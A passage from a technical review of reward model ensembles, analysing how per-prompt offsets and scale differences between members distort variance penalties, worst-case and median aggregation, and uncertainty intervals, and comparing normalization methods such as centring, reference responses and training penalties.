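Afrin and Shihab prove bounds for best-of-n, assuming that the errors in the ensemble mean have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. If the ensemble picks the best-scoring of $K$ candidates, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most $\bar b + \sqrt{2v\log K}$ in expectation, where $\bar b$ is the average offset. The winner's expected quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$, which does not depend on $\bar b$. For $v = 0.5$ and 32 candidates,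 an average offset of 3 raises the first bound from 1.86 to 4.86 and leaves the second at 3.72. The offset makes the winner's score a bad estimate of its quality but does not make the choice worse. The mean is still vulnerable to errors that the ensemble members share, which count towards $v$.

Offsets don't change how the ensemble mean ranks responses to the same prompt, but they can change how it ranks responses to different prompts. Developers who filter training data often score responses to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt can then change which responses are kept. Averaging reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If five members have independent offsets with a standard deviation of 2, their average offset still varies from prompt to prompt with a standard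 deviation of 0.89.

### How a variance penalty reweights the members

Substituting the three terms into the variance penalty gives

$$\bar r(y) - \lambda s^2(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big[1 - 2\lambda(b_i - \bar b)\big]\,c_i(y) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big(c_i(y)\big) + \text{constant},$$

where the constant is the same for every response to the prompt. The penalty that developers intended is $\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i(c_i(y))$. But the offsets also change how much each member counts. A member with a below-average offset counts for more than its equal share and one with an above-average offset counts for less. If a member's offset exceeds the average by more than $1/(2\lambda)$, its weight is negative, and the ensemble rewards responses for scoring badly with that member.

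In the example, the offsets of A, B and C after the shifts are −0.67, 2 and 0.67, or −1.33, 1.33 and 0 relative to their average. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the members' weights are 2.33, −0.33 and 1, so B's low score for $y_3$ now counts slightly in favour of $y_3$, and A's high score counts more than double.

Larger offsets have larger effects. With offsets of −10 for A and +10 for B, the variance penalty would put $y_3$ 12 points ahead of $y_1$. Reversing the signs would put $y_1$ 14.7 points ahead. The ensemble mean rates the two responses equally in both cases.

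The adversarial rule of Hahami and colleagues, which the variance penalty approximates, has a milder version of the same defect, because offsets can make the members' weights very unequal but not negative. The rule averages $e^{-r_i(y)/c}$ over the members, where $c$ is the adversary's penalty coefficient, so an offset $b_i$ multiplies member $i$'s term by $e^{-b_i/c}$. For $c = 1$, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$, the relative weights of A, B and C in the shifted example are 75%, 5% and 20%.

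### Why the minimum and median follow single members

The worst-case score for a response $y$ is the lowest value of $c_i(y) + b_i$ across the ensemble's members. If the members' offsets are close together, different members can set the minimum for different responses. But if the gap between the lowest offset and the next lowest is larger than the difference between any two members' centred scores on any response, the member with the lowest offset sets the minimum for every response, and the ensemble ranks the responses exactly as that member does. Which member has the lowest offset may be due to chance and can change from prompt to prompt.

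Before the shifts, the worst-case scores in the example are 1, 0 and −1, which are B's scores. After the shifts, they are −1, −2 and 1, which are A's. The shifts therefore move $y_3$ from last to first in the worst-case ranking.

Even moderate offsets can cause this. Among five normally distributed offsets with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest is on average 1.3 points below the second lowest. If members' centred scores usually differ by less than a point, the same member will often give the lowest score for every response.

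Free offsets also undermine the worst-case score's protection against overestimation. One member may give a response a low score only because that member scores everything low, not because the response is bad.

The median has the same problem. Shifts of −2 and +2 happen not to change it in the example, but shifts of −10 for A and +10 for C make B's score the median for every response, so $y_1$ wins. Shifts of −10 for B and +10 for C make A's score the median instead, and $y_3$ wins. The median protects an ensemble against one extreme score for a single response, but not against offsets that put the same member in the middle for every response.

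Eisenstein and colleagues tested the minimum, the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation, and found that the minimum performed worst. They trained their comparison-based models with an added term that limits the offsets, so this result is not evidence that offsets harmed the minimum.

### Intervals around the scores

Offsets also distort rules that use the spread to judge whether a predicted preference is reliable. *RewardUQ* gives each response an interval equal to the ensemble mean plus or minus a multiple of the members' standard deviation. A predicted preference counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. The lowest plausible probability that one response is preferred uses the bottom of its interval and the top of the other's, and the highest uses the top of its interval and the bottom of the other's.

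In the example, the members originally agree on the scores of $y_1$ and $y_2$, so the interval method gives the single points 1 and 0 and a preference probability of exactly 73%. After the shifts, the standard deviation is 2 for both responses, now dividing by $k-1$ as *RewardUQ* does. Intervals of one standard deviation either side of the mean run from −1 to 3 and from −2 to 2, so the preference probability could be anything from 5% to 99%, even though each member still predicts 73%. The range is this wide because the interval method lets the two scores vary independently, while an offset always moves them together. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* are trained with a penalty that keeps offsets small, so its published results may not be distorted this badly.

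### Average disagreement over many responses

Afrin and Shihab split an ensemble's expected disagreement into a part from offsets and a part from errors. They write judge $j$'s score as

$$r_j(y) = q(y) + b_j + e_j(y),$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $b_j$ is the judge's offset for the prompt and $e_j$ is the error that remains. They define the offset so that it includes the judge's average error over the responses that a stated source, such as a language model, generates for the prompt. If a judge overrates those responses by 2 points on average, the 2 points belong to $b_j$. The remaining errors of each judge then average to zero.

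Let $D(y)$ be the pointwise variance of the judges' scores. The quality $q(y)$ is common to all judges and does not affect it. Averaging over the responses gives

$$\mathbb{E}_y[D(y)] = \mathrm{Var}_j(b_j) + \mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{Var}_j(e_j(y))\big].$$

This formula has no covariance term because the term $2\,\mathrm{Cov}_j(e_j(y), b_j)$, which is present for a single response, averages to zero over responses. The offsets are the same for every response, so averaging the covariance over responses amounts to replacing each judge's error with its average, which is zero.

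The averages in the example's second table follow the same pattern. Before the shifts, the average disagreement is 0.59 from centred scores plus 0.30 from offsets, or 0.89. Afterwards it is 0.59 plus 1.19, or 1.78. The covariance terms after the shifts, 1.19, 1.19 and −2.37, sum to zero apart from rounding, but they still determine which response has the lowest variance. Afrin and Shihab's formula is therefore suitable for comparing average disagreement between prompts, but it doesn't justify choosing among responses by their variance.

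The cancellation also depends on which responses are in the average. As reinforcement learning changes the policy's responses, errors that averaged to zero over the old responses may not do so over the new ones. Defining new offsets for the new responses makes the formula hold again, but these offsets can differ from the old ones even though no reward model has changed.

### How large the offsets are

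*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) provides the most direct evidence. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, then used them to score the accepted and rejected responses in four test datasets on a scale from 1 to 20. For each prompt, they computed the variance across models of the accepted response's score and of the difference between the two responses' scores. Offsets cannot affect the second variance.

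Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the pointwise variance comes from offsets. If we take each model's offset to be its mean score over the two responses, the average pointwise variance of the pair equals the variance of the offsets plus a quarter of the variance of the score difference. The last column is based on the assumption that scores for rejected responses vary across models as much as those for accepted ones.

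| Dataset | Mean variance of accepted response's score | Mean variance of score difference | Estimated share from offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 86% |
| Chat-hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 96% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 93% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | over 99% |

Pointwise variance is also a poor guide to where the models disagree about preferences. It is lowest on Chat, where the difference variance is highest. On Reasoning, the pointwise variance is slightly higher than on Chat, although the difference variance is 26 times smaller.

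For Chat-hard, the estimated standard deviation of the offsets is 2.2, while the centred variance is only 0.20. If the offsets are unrelated to the centred rewards, chance correlation among ten members would give a covariance term of about 0.65, positive or negative, which is three times the centred variance. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a term of that size moves a response's penalized score by only 0.065 points, which would change which response is selected only when scores are close. At $\lambda = 1$, it would move the score by 0.65.

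Banerjee and colleagues derive a risk measure that is in principle unaffected by offsets, because it uses the full covariance matrix of the rewards, including the covariances between responses. In the example, moving 10% of the probability from $y_2$ to $y_1$ changes the expected reward by 0.1 times the gap between their rewards. All members agree on that gap, so the change has zero variance. In their experiments, however, they use only the variances of single responses, because they do not estimate the covariances. With the shifted scores, this approximation gives the same move a variance of 0.053, because it treats the offset as independent noise in each response, so the offset no longer cancels.

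The ten-model experiment does not show how much of the offset variance comes from one constant per model, which is easy to subtract, and how much from constants that differ between prompts. The per-model constants can amount to whole points of reward, as they do for the summarization models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

Afrin and Shihab standardize each judge's scores in their audits, which removes each judge's overall offset. They note that this need not remove offsets specific to a prompt. In one audit, with two judges and 120 prompts, the measured disagreement was 0.176. A fitted model with equal error variances and no differences in prompt offsets predicted 0.147. The excess could come from offsets or from unequal error variances, and the audit does not separate the two.

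On the HelpSteer2 dataset, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski find that differences between prompts account for 45% to 64% of the score variance within each of three reward models trained on comparisons, but about 0% of the variance in human ratings of the same responses. Unconstrained offsets can't be the only cause, because three models trained on ratings, which do constrain the level, have shares of 34% to 57%. Learned responses to features of the prompt must therefore explain a good part of the variance. On the older HelpSteer dataset, where human ratings do differ between prompts, the models' average scores for a prompt correlate with the average ratings at 0.40 to 0.58, so the levels also contain some information about quality.

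Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, finds an even larger prompt-level share in a different setting. A language model scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in its scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. The scores correlated with the labels at 0.47 overall but at 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the response with the highest score captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over a random choice. Agreement over a whole dataset can therefore come mostly from differences between prompts and reveal little about how well the scores distinguish between responses to the same prompt. The same could happen when developers correlate two ensemble members' scores across many prompts to check whether they agree.

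Neither study measures how offsets differ between ensemble members. If all members gave cooking prompts 3 extra points, the scores would vary more between prompts, but the members would not disagree more. Landesberg's judge also gave absolute scores, and the reference labels show that much of the variation between prompts was not arbitrary.

None of these studies reports how much members' offsets vary across prompts after subtracting each member's overall level, how large the covariance term is on real responses, or how often that term changes which response a variance penalty selects. Anyone with an ensemble could measure all three by having every member score the same several responses to each of many prompts. The evidence so far supports the claim that offsets are large overall, but the damage they do to choices within a prompt has only been calculated.

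## How differences in scale distort disagreement

Ensemble members can rank all responses in the same order and still disagree about how far apart the responses are. The variance of their scores for a response then grows with the square of the score, so penalizing variance can place an excellent response below a mediocre one. This disagreement is sometimes only a side effect of training, but when comparisons determine the scale, it reflects real uncertainty about how strong people's preferences are.

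### Members that agree on everything except scale

Suppose the responses to a prompt have common scores $u(y)$, and member $k$ gives each response the score $a_k u(y)$, where $a_k$ is positive. The ensemble mean is $\bar a\,u(y)$, and the pointwise variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_k\big(a_k u(y)\big) = u(y)^2\,\mathrm{Var}_k(a_k).$$

The variance is zero at $u = 0$ and grows as $u$ moves away from zero in either direction, even though all members agree on every ordering. This happens in the earlier example, where members give different numbers of points per cited source.

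If an ensemble has three members with scales of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the scales have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/6. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalized score is then $u - u^2/12$, which rises until $u = 6$ and then falls.

| $u$ | Members' scores | Variance | Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Mean minus one standard deviation | Worst-case score | Adversarial rule, $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
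| 4 | 2, 4, 6 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.37 | 2 | 2.96 |
| 6 | 3, 6, 9 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.55 | 3 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 5, 10, 15 | 16.67 | 1.67 | 5.92 | 5 | 6.09 |

Every member rates the response with $u = 10$ far above the others, but the variance penalty puts it last. The other three rules keep the members' order. For positive $u$, subtracting $\lambda$ standard deviations gives $u(1 - 0.41\lambda)$, which increases with $u$ as long as $\lambda$ is below about 2.45. The variance penalty approximates the adversarial rule of Hahami and colleagues, which always increases with $u$ because its slope is a weighted average of the members' scales, so the reversal comes from the approximation.

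Rules that preserve the order of responses can still distort the gaps between their scores. The worst-case score is $0.5u$ for positive $u$ and $1.5u$ for negative $u$, so a gap below zero becomes three times as large as the same gap above it. This doesn't affect best-of-n, which depends only on the order, but it does affect reinforcement learning, which trades off reward gaps against the KL penalty.

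### The result depends on where zero is

Each member's offset is free, so the comparisons support the scores $a_k(u - z)$ as well as $a_k u$, for any $z$. But the choice of $z$ changes which response the variance penalty selects:

| Zero placed at | Penalized score for $u = 10$ | Penalized score for $u = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| $z = 0$ | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| $z = 4$ | 3.00 | 0 |
| $z = 7$ | 2.25 | −3.75 |
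| $z = 10$ | 0 | −9.00 |

Centring each member's scores removes the arbitrary offset by putting zero at the average response, but differences in scale then make the best and worst responses look the most uncertain. In best-of-n, a penalty for disagreement therefore falls most heavily on the best responses, which developers are trying to find.

Differences in scale can also make variance grow during reinforcement learning. When Coste and colleagues used PPO to raise an ensemble's mean score, the ensemble's variance grew almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold when 25% of the labels were wrong. With a variance penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, it grew by only about 20% in the noisy case. They suggest that optimizing the mean exploits members that overestimate the reward, and that the penalty prevents this. But if the members differed only in scale, variance would triple once $u$ had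 risen by 73%. A variance penalty would also slow the rise in $u$, so the result fits both explanations.

### The penalty coefficient has a unit

Multiplying all scores by $c$ multiplies their mean by $c$ and their variance by $c^2$. The penalized score becomes

$$c\,\bar r - \lambda c^2 s^2 = c\,(\bar r - \lambda c\, s^2),$$

which ranks responses as the original scores would with a coefficient of $\lambda c$. In the example, doubling all scores moves the peak from $u = 6$ to $u = 3$, and halving $\lambda$ moves it back. A coefficient on the standard deviation has no unit and needs no such correction.

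A value of $\lambda$ tuned for one ensemble therefore doesn't carry over to another with a different scale. Coste and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0.5$ worked best for best-of-n, but many other values also worked well, and they conclude that developers may not need to tune it. The members of their ensemble differed only in random seed, so they probably had similar scales. For an ensemble with scores three times as large, the equivalent of 0.5 would be about 0.17.

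Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) address the same problem for the variance of one model's scores across a policy's responses in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* This variance also grows with $c^2$, so they normalize the scores before comparing models. They prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make reinforcement learning arbitrarily slow if its scores are too close together. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so equally accurate ensemble members can have very different scales.

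### Members with larger scales dominate the mean

Suppose that, before scaling, two members score $y$ one unit above $y'$ and a third scores it one unit below. If the first two have a scale of 1 and the third has a scale of 5, the average gap is $(1 + 1 - 5)/3 = -1$, so $y'$ gets the higher average score even though two of the three members score $y$ higher. The ensemble baseline in *CSPF* (2026), which combines different kinds of reward models, averages normalized scores instead of raw ones.

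Whether the third member's influence is justified depends on what its scale means. If its scores are accurate log-odds, a gap of 5 means 99% of people prefer $y'$, which is much stronger evidence than two predictions that 73% prefer $y$. If its scale is large only because it trained for longer, its influence is unjustified.

### How much scales differ in practice

Let $\rho$ be the standard deviation of the members' scales divided by their mean, and let $m$ be the ensemble mean score, measured from the point where all members agree. The penalized score is $m - \lambda\rho^2 m^2$, which peaks at $m = 1/(2\lambda\rho^2)$. In the three-member example, $\rho$ is 41%.

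Members that differ only in their random seed seem to be much closer in scale than that. In the reproduction of the Reddit summarization experiment, the standard deviation of a model's scores varied by 4% to 15% across four seeds. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalized score would peak at 44 or higher, far above the scores these models usually give.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, offer a partial explanation. A score is the product of the length of the head's weight vector, the length of the network's internal representation and the cosine of the angle between them. Across four seeds for each model, the weight vector's length stayed near 1 after training. But the distance between the representations of preferred and rejected responses grew with each epoch in Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models, and became more variable. This suggests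 that members trained for different numbers of epochs would differ in scale. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a term to the loss to restrain the growth of score gaps.

The treatment of labels affects a reward model's scale more than the seed does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained Bradley-Terry models on the same comparisons, using either the majority label for each comparison or every annotator's label separately. On held-out MultiPref comparisons where annotators largely agreed, the majority-label model gave the response it scored higher an average preference probability of 79%, and the other model gave 67%. These averages correspond to reward gaps of roughly 1.3 and 0.7, so the scales differ by a factor of almost two. On HelpSteer2 the averages were much closer, at 75% and 72%.

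Zhang and colleagues also tested two public reward models on MultiPref. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward separated the responses in high-agreement pairs by 7.33 points on average. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B predicted an average preference of 84%, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.7 in log-odds. Nemotron's training combines comparisons with ratings, so its scores need not be in log-odds.

| What differs between members | Approximate $\rho$ | Mean score at which the penalized score peaks, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
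|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 4–15% | 44 or more |
| Majority or individual labels, MultiPref | 30% | 11 |
| Nemotron and Skywork | 63% | 2.5 |

The last two rows are rough, because an average probability does not determine the average gap, but the rows differ enough to show when reversals are likely. An ensemble of Nemotron and Skywork would have an average gap of about 4.5 on these pairs, well past the peak at 2.5. In ensembles that vary only the seed, reversals should be rare, and the free offsets are a bigger concern.

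### When a difference in scale is real uncertainty

Where the comparisons determine the scale, members with different scales make different predictions. If two responses differ by 2 in $u$, the members with scales of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 predict that 73%, 88% and 95% of people prefer the better one. Another hundred labels for this pair would help to determine the true percentage, so the disagreement is epistemic uncertainty.

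The disagreement may reflect the annotators rather than the responses, because noisier labels shrink the learned reward gaps just as smaller differences in quality do. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the noise lowers a simulated annotator's accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%.

Uncertainty about the strength of preferences does not affect best-of-n with a single reward, because only the order of the responses counts. It matters in reinforcement learning, where a stronger preference justifies moving further from the starting model, and when developers add the reward to another reward.

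Even then, pointwise variance exaggerates the uncertainty at extreme scores. If the responses differ by 10 in $u$, the three members predict that the higher-scoring one will be preferred 99.3%, 99.995% and over 99.999% of the time. The variance of the gap is 25 times as large as for a difference of 2, but all three members now predict that almost everyone will prefer the same response.

More data will not always make the ensemble members agree. If three annotators each independently have a 67% chance of preferring a response, the majority will prefer it 75% of the time. A model trained on majority labels and a model trained on individual labels can therefore give different predictions and both be right, so developers have to choose whether to predict the majority's preference or an individual's.

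### Separating scale from other disagreement

Developers can detect differences in scale without new labels. For many pairs of responses, they compute the gap between the two scores each member gives and plot it against the ensemble's mean gap. If the members differ only in scale, each member's points lie on a straight line through the origin, and the slope is its relative scale. Scatter around the line is disagreement about particular responses.

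The variance of score gaps alone is not enough to tell differences in preference from differences in scale. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, found substantial variance across ten reward models in the score gaps between accepted and rejected responses, and concluded that the models' disagreement reflects "meaningful variance in learned preferences". The result rules out offsets as the only cause, but differences in scale would also produce it. For example, if three models have scales of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, a gap of 4 in $u$ becomes score gaps of 2, 4 and 6. Their variance is 2.67, although the models agree on the order of the responses.

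Banerjee and colleagues built the ten models in their ensemble as heads on one shared language model. They trained one head together with the whole network, then froze the network and added nine new heads. The original head trained for longer, so its scale may differ from the others', which is worth checking.

### Fitting a temperature for each member

To find out whether a member's scale is right, developers need comparisons that it did not train on. They can divide all its score gaps by a positive number $T_k$, called a temperature, and choose the value that best predicts the held-out labels:

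$$T_k = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\sum_{j} \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_k(x_j,y_j^+) - r_k(x_j,y_j^-)}{T}\right).$$

A temperature above 1 means the member was overconfident, and a temperature below 1 means it was underconfident. Temperature scaling changes the sharpness of the predictions but not their ranking (*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, 2026). The procedure can follow *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), which fits a separate temperature for each training objective, configuration and seed on 11,026 comparisons, then evaluates the predictions on 11,535 others with different prompts.

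Suppose the member with a scale of 1 is correct. The fitted temperatures will be close to 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and dividing by them makes the three members agree, so the original disagreement was miscalibration that existing data could correct. If a wide range of temperatures fits the held-out data almost equally well, the uncertainty about scale is real.

The number of comparisons needed to estimate a reward's scale depends on the size of the reward gaps. For pairs with a true gap of 2, a hundred comparisons give a standard error of about 15%, and 11,026 comparisons reduce it to about 1.5%. On average, a hundred such comparisons favour a scale of 1 over a scale of 1.5 by odds of about 60 to 1. For pairs with a true gap of 10, equally strong evidence would require more than 20,000 comparisons. A temperature fitted mostly on moderate gaps therefore corrects large gaps only if the same scale applies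 to both.

Fitting every member's scale on the same held-out comparisons also gives the members a shared error, so they can agree on the scale more closely than the data justify. Developers can avoid this by fitting each member's scale on its own bootstrap sample of those comparisons.

A fitted temperature reflects a member's accuracy as well as its scale. If a member's gaps are unrelated to the labels, the best temperature is very large and shrinks its scores towards zero. This is usually good, because an uninformative member should have little influence on the mean. But a member's accuracy can't replace the calibration check. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) grouped reward models' predictions on RewardBench 2 by predicted probability and compared each group's average prediction with the observed frequency. Better-calibrated models were usually more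 accurate, but the relationship was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

Calibrating the members does not guarantee a calibrated ensemble. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) reports that fitting a separate temperature to each classifier can improve its calibration without improving the ensemble's. One likely reason is that averaging different probabilities gives a less extreme result. Developers who need calibrated predictions from the ensemble can fit one more temperature to its combined output.

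Temperatures can also become outdated. Hong and colleagues found that the typical length of a standard reward model's internal representations changed on unfamiliar prompts and responses, so the scale of its rewards may change on them too. To check the temperatures during reinforcement learning, developers would need new comparisons between the current policy's responses.

Dividing by a temperature does not remove a member's offset, because the temperature depends only on score gaps. If the offset is 6 and the temperature is 1.5, the divided scores still have an arbitrary offset of 4.

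## Ways of normalizing the members' scores

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of each member's scores, so developers have to choose one. They can add a term to the training loss or adjust the scores after training. Some methods also change the scale.

| Method | Calculation | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring within a prompt | Subtract the member's mean over the candidate responses | The offset for each prompt | Scale |
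| Reference response | Subtract the member's score for one chosen response | The offset for each prompt | Scale |
| Pair-sum penalty | Add the squared sum of each training pair's scores to the loss | Most of the offset on training pairs | Scale, offsets on new responses |
| Batch penalty | Add the squared mean score of each batch to the loss | The member's overall level | Scale, most differences in offset between prompts |
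| Standardizing over a dataset | Subtract the dataset mean and divide by the dataset's standard deviation | Overall level and overall spread | Differences in offset between prompts |
| Standardizing within a prompt | Subtract the prompt's mean and divide by its standard deviation | Offset and scale for each prompt | Relative positions among the candidates |
| Ranks | Replace each score by its rank among the candidates | Offset, scale and any other increasing distortion | Order |
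| Anchor labels | Train on labels for single responses as well as on comparisons | Offset, and scale where it is free | Errors in the labels |

### Centring within a prompt

Developers get the centred scores $c_i(y)$ by subtracting each member's mean score over a prompt's $n$ candidate responses. This requires no retraining and removes the offset exactly, even when the offset varies irregularly between prompts, but it does not change the scale.

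In the three-member example, the centred variances of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ were 0.30, 0.30 and 1.19, or 1.78 in total, both before and after the shifts. The disputed response, $y_3$, has the highest variance, as it should. But $y_1$ and $y_2$ also have variance, although all members agree exactly on the gap between them. Centring subtracts an average that includes $y_3$, so a third of each member's deviation on $y_3$ passes to each of the other two responses.

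### One response as the zero

Developers can also subtract each member's score for a reference response to the same prompt, which removes the offset just as exactly. Every member then gives the reference response a score of zero, so its variance is zero. The variance of any other response equals the variance, across members, of the difference between its original score and the reference's.

| Zero | Variance of $y_1$ | Variance of $y_2$ | Variance of $y_3$ | Total | Choice of the variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
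|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.19 | 1.78 | $y_1$ |
| $y_1$ | 0 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 | $y_1$ |
| $y_2$ | 0 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 | $y_1$ |
| $y_3$ | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 | 5.33 | $y_3$ |

All four rows describe the same members with the same predictions. Choosing $y_3$ as the reference makes the most disputed response look certain and changes which response the penalty selects.

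A theorem of Wu and colleagues explains the totals. They consider constraints that set some weighted sum of the scores to zero, which include both centring and the use of a reference. Among these, requiring the plain sum to be zero gives the smallest total variance. Their variances describe how far estimated scores would vary from one dataset to another, but the same algebra applies to variances across members. Let $d_i$ be any further amount that one subtracts from member $i$'s centred scores. Then

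$$\sum_y \mathrm{Var}_i\big(c_i(y) - d_i\big) = \sum_y \mathrm{Var}_i\big(c_i(y)\big) + n\,\mathrm{Var}_i(d_i).$$

The covariance terms cancel because each member's centred scores sum to zero. The last term can't be negative, so no other zero gives a smaller total. With a reference response, $d_i$ is the member's centred score for that response. Using $y_1$ adds 3 × 0.30, or 0.89 before rounding, and using $y_3$ adds 3 × 1.19, or 3.56. (The published proof omits the factor $n$, which does not affect its conclusion.)

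Wu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a survey from March 2020, in which statisticians at Carnegie Mellon University asked their department about favourite online activities during the pandemic. The 52 respondents made 750 comparisons among 21 activities. A standard software package used "Virtual Meeting" as the reference because it came first in the data. Respondents had compared it only 8 times, while the average activity appeared in about 71 comparisons. For evenly matched activities, the standard error of a score is roughly 0.7 with 8 comparisons and roughly 0.24 with 71.

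When "Virtual Meeting" was the reference, its score was exactly 0 with no uncertainty, and the other 20 activities had very wide intervals. When the scores were constrained to sum to zero instead, "Virtual Meeting" had a wide interval and the others had fairly narrow ones. Wu and colleagues strongly recommend this constraint, and it is clearly the better choice for a chart of scores with error bars.

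Still, choosing the constraint with the smallest total variance is a convention and does not reveal a true zero. The gap between any two responses has the same variance under all the constraints. In the example, a variance of 0.30 for $y_1$ measures disagreement about how much better $y_1$ is than the average of the three responses. With $y_2$ as the zero, the variance of $y_1$ is 0 because the members agree on how much better $y_1$ is than $y_2$. Both numbers are correct, and no further comparisons could show that either one is the real uncertainty of $y_1$.

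With a reference response, unlike with centring, a response's adjusted score doesn't depend on the other candidates. This requires one extra score per member and prompt. The members may disagree about the quality of the reference, but averaging several references reduces this risk. Developers also need a reference for every prompt, because a single constant per model, such as the one in the reproduction of the Reddit summarization experiment, doesn't remove each prompt's own offset.

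### How the candidates affect centring

Suppose the language model produces more responses like $y_3$, which the members score just as they score $y_3$. Let $p$ be the share of such responses among the candidates, with the rest like $y_1$ and $y_2$. After centring, the variances are

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_1) = 2.67\,p^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y_3) = 2.67\,(1-p)^2.$$

With $p = 1/3$, these are 0.30 and 1.19, as before. With $p = 0.6$, they are 0.96 and 0.43, so $y_3$ looks more certain than $y_1$. The two have the same ensemble mean, so the variance penalty switches from favoring $y_1$ to favoring $y_3$ as soon as $p$ exceeds one half, even though no member's preferences have changed.

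Reinforcement learning could make this worse. As the policy produces more responses like $y_3$, the average moves towards them and their variance falls, so the penalty for producing them weakens. When nearly all candidates are like $y_3$, their variance is close to zero, although the members still disagree just as much about whether $y_3$ is better than $y_1$. Developers can avoid this by centring on a fixed set of responses, such as several that the starting model generated. Responses unlike that set may then get high variances, which is reasonable if the aim is to be cautious about moving away from it.

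Centring also causes problems when there are few candidates. A single response always has a centred score of 0. With two responses, the centred scores are plus and minus half the difference between the original scores, so both have the same variance, a quarter of the variance of that difference. The variances therefore can't show which response is the uncertain one.

### A penalty on the sum of each training pair

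Eisenstein and colleagues deal with offsets during training by penalizing the squared sum of each pair's scores. The loss for one comparison becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big) + \eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. Their paper prints the term with a plus sign in a likelihood that training maximizes, which would push the sums away from zero. The authors describe the opposite aim, and *RewardUQ* adds the term to a loss, where the sign is right.

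Scores of 3 and 2 have the same gap as scores of 0.5 and −0.5, but the penalty is $25\eta$ for the first pair and 0 for the second. The term therefore adjusts the level of the scores without acting directly on their gap, and it does not normalize their scale. If it worked perfectly, the two scores in each pair would average zero, whether both responses were excellent or both were poor.

*RewardUQ* calls this a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which collects comparisons in rounds, uses a similar centring penalty for an ensemble of heads, for the same reason. The other penalty in *RewardUQ* keeps the heads near their random starting weights. It also tends to preserve their random initial offsets, so the two penalties can pull the offset in different directions.

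The penalty's main weakness is that it applies only to training pairs. Suppose that in every pair, one response cites a source and the other cites none. One member adds 1.5 points for a source and another adds 0.5. The penalty brings the first member's scores to 0.75 and −0.75 and the second's to 0.25 and −0.25, so neither has an offset on these pairs. Later, the policy learns to cite five sources in every response. If the members extrapolate linearly, the first scores these responses around 6.75 and the second around 2.25. Their offsets now differ by 4.5 points, even if both members give the same gaps between the new responses.

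The difference between the members' scores reflects what they learned about sources. It is irrelevant to a choice among responses that all cite five sources, but it would dominate the variance across members on each response. Developers can check for such offsets by having the members score several current responses to each prompt and comparing the members' average scores. Subtracting each member's average for a prompt from its scores removes the offsets exactly, whether or not training included the penalty.

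### A penalty on the mean of each batch

Hong and colleagues propose a looser constraint, which they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization. For a batch $B$ of training pairs, they add this term to the loss, multiplied by a coefficient:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{j \in B}\big[r(x_j,y_j^+) + r(x_j,y_j^-)\big]\Big)^2.$$

If one prompt's scores average 3 and another's average −3, they cancel and the batch penalty is zero. In randomly drawn batches the cancellation is rarely perfect. Let $m$ be the average score of a pair, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\mathrm{Var}(m)$ across pairs. The expected batch penalty is then $\mu^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m)/|B|$, while the expected pair-sum penalty is $4\big(\mu^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m)\big)$. So with 64 pairs per batch, the batch penalty's effect on differences between prompts, relative to its effect on the overall level, is 64 times weaker than the pair-sum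 penalty's.

The paper also gives a gradient for the penalty, but this gradient does not match the formula. Under the formula, the gradient is the same for every score in the batch and proportional to the batch mean. The printed gradient is proportional to each response's own score, which would be correct for a penalty on the average squared score. That penalty would shrink large scores of either sign, and so would also restrain the scale. Hong and colleagues attribute the method's benefits to its effect on extreme scores, which fits the printed gradient better than the formula.

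They aimed to make single reward models more robust. In their largest test, they used an 8-billion-parameter model, 80,000 comparisons and RM-Bench, a benchmark that groups pairs of responses by difficulty. The table gives accuracy in percent.

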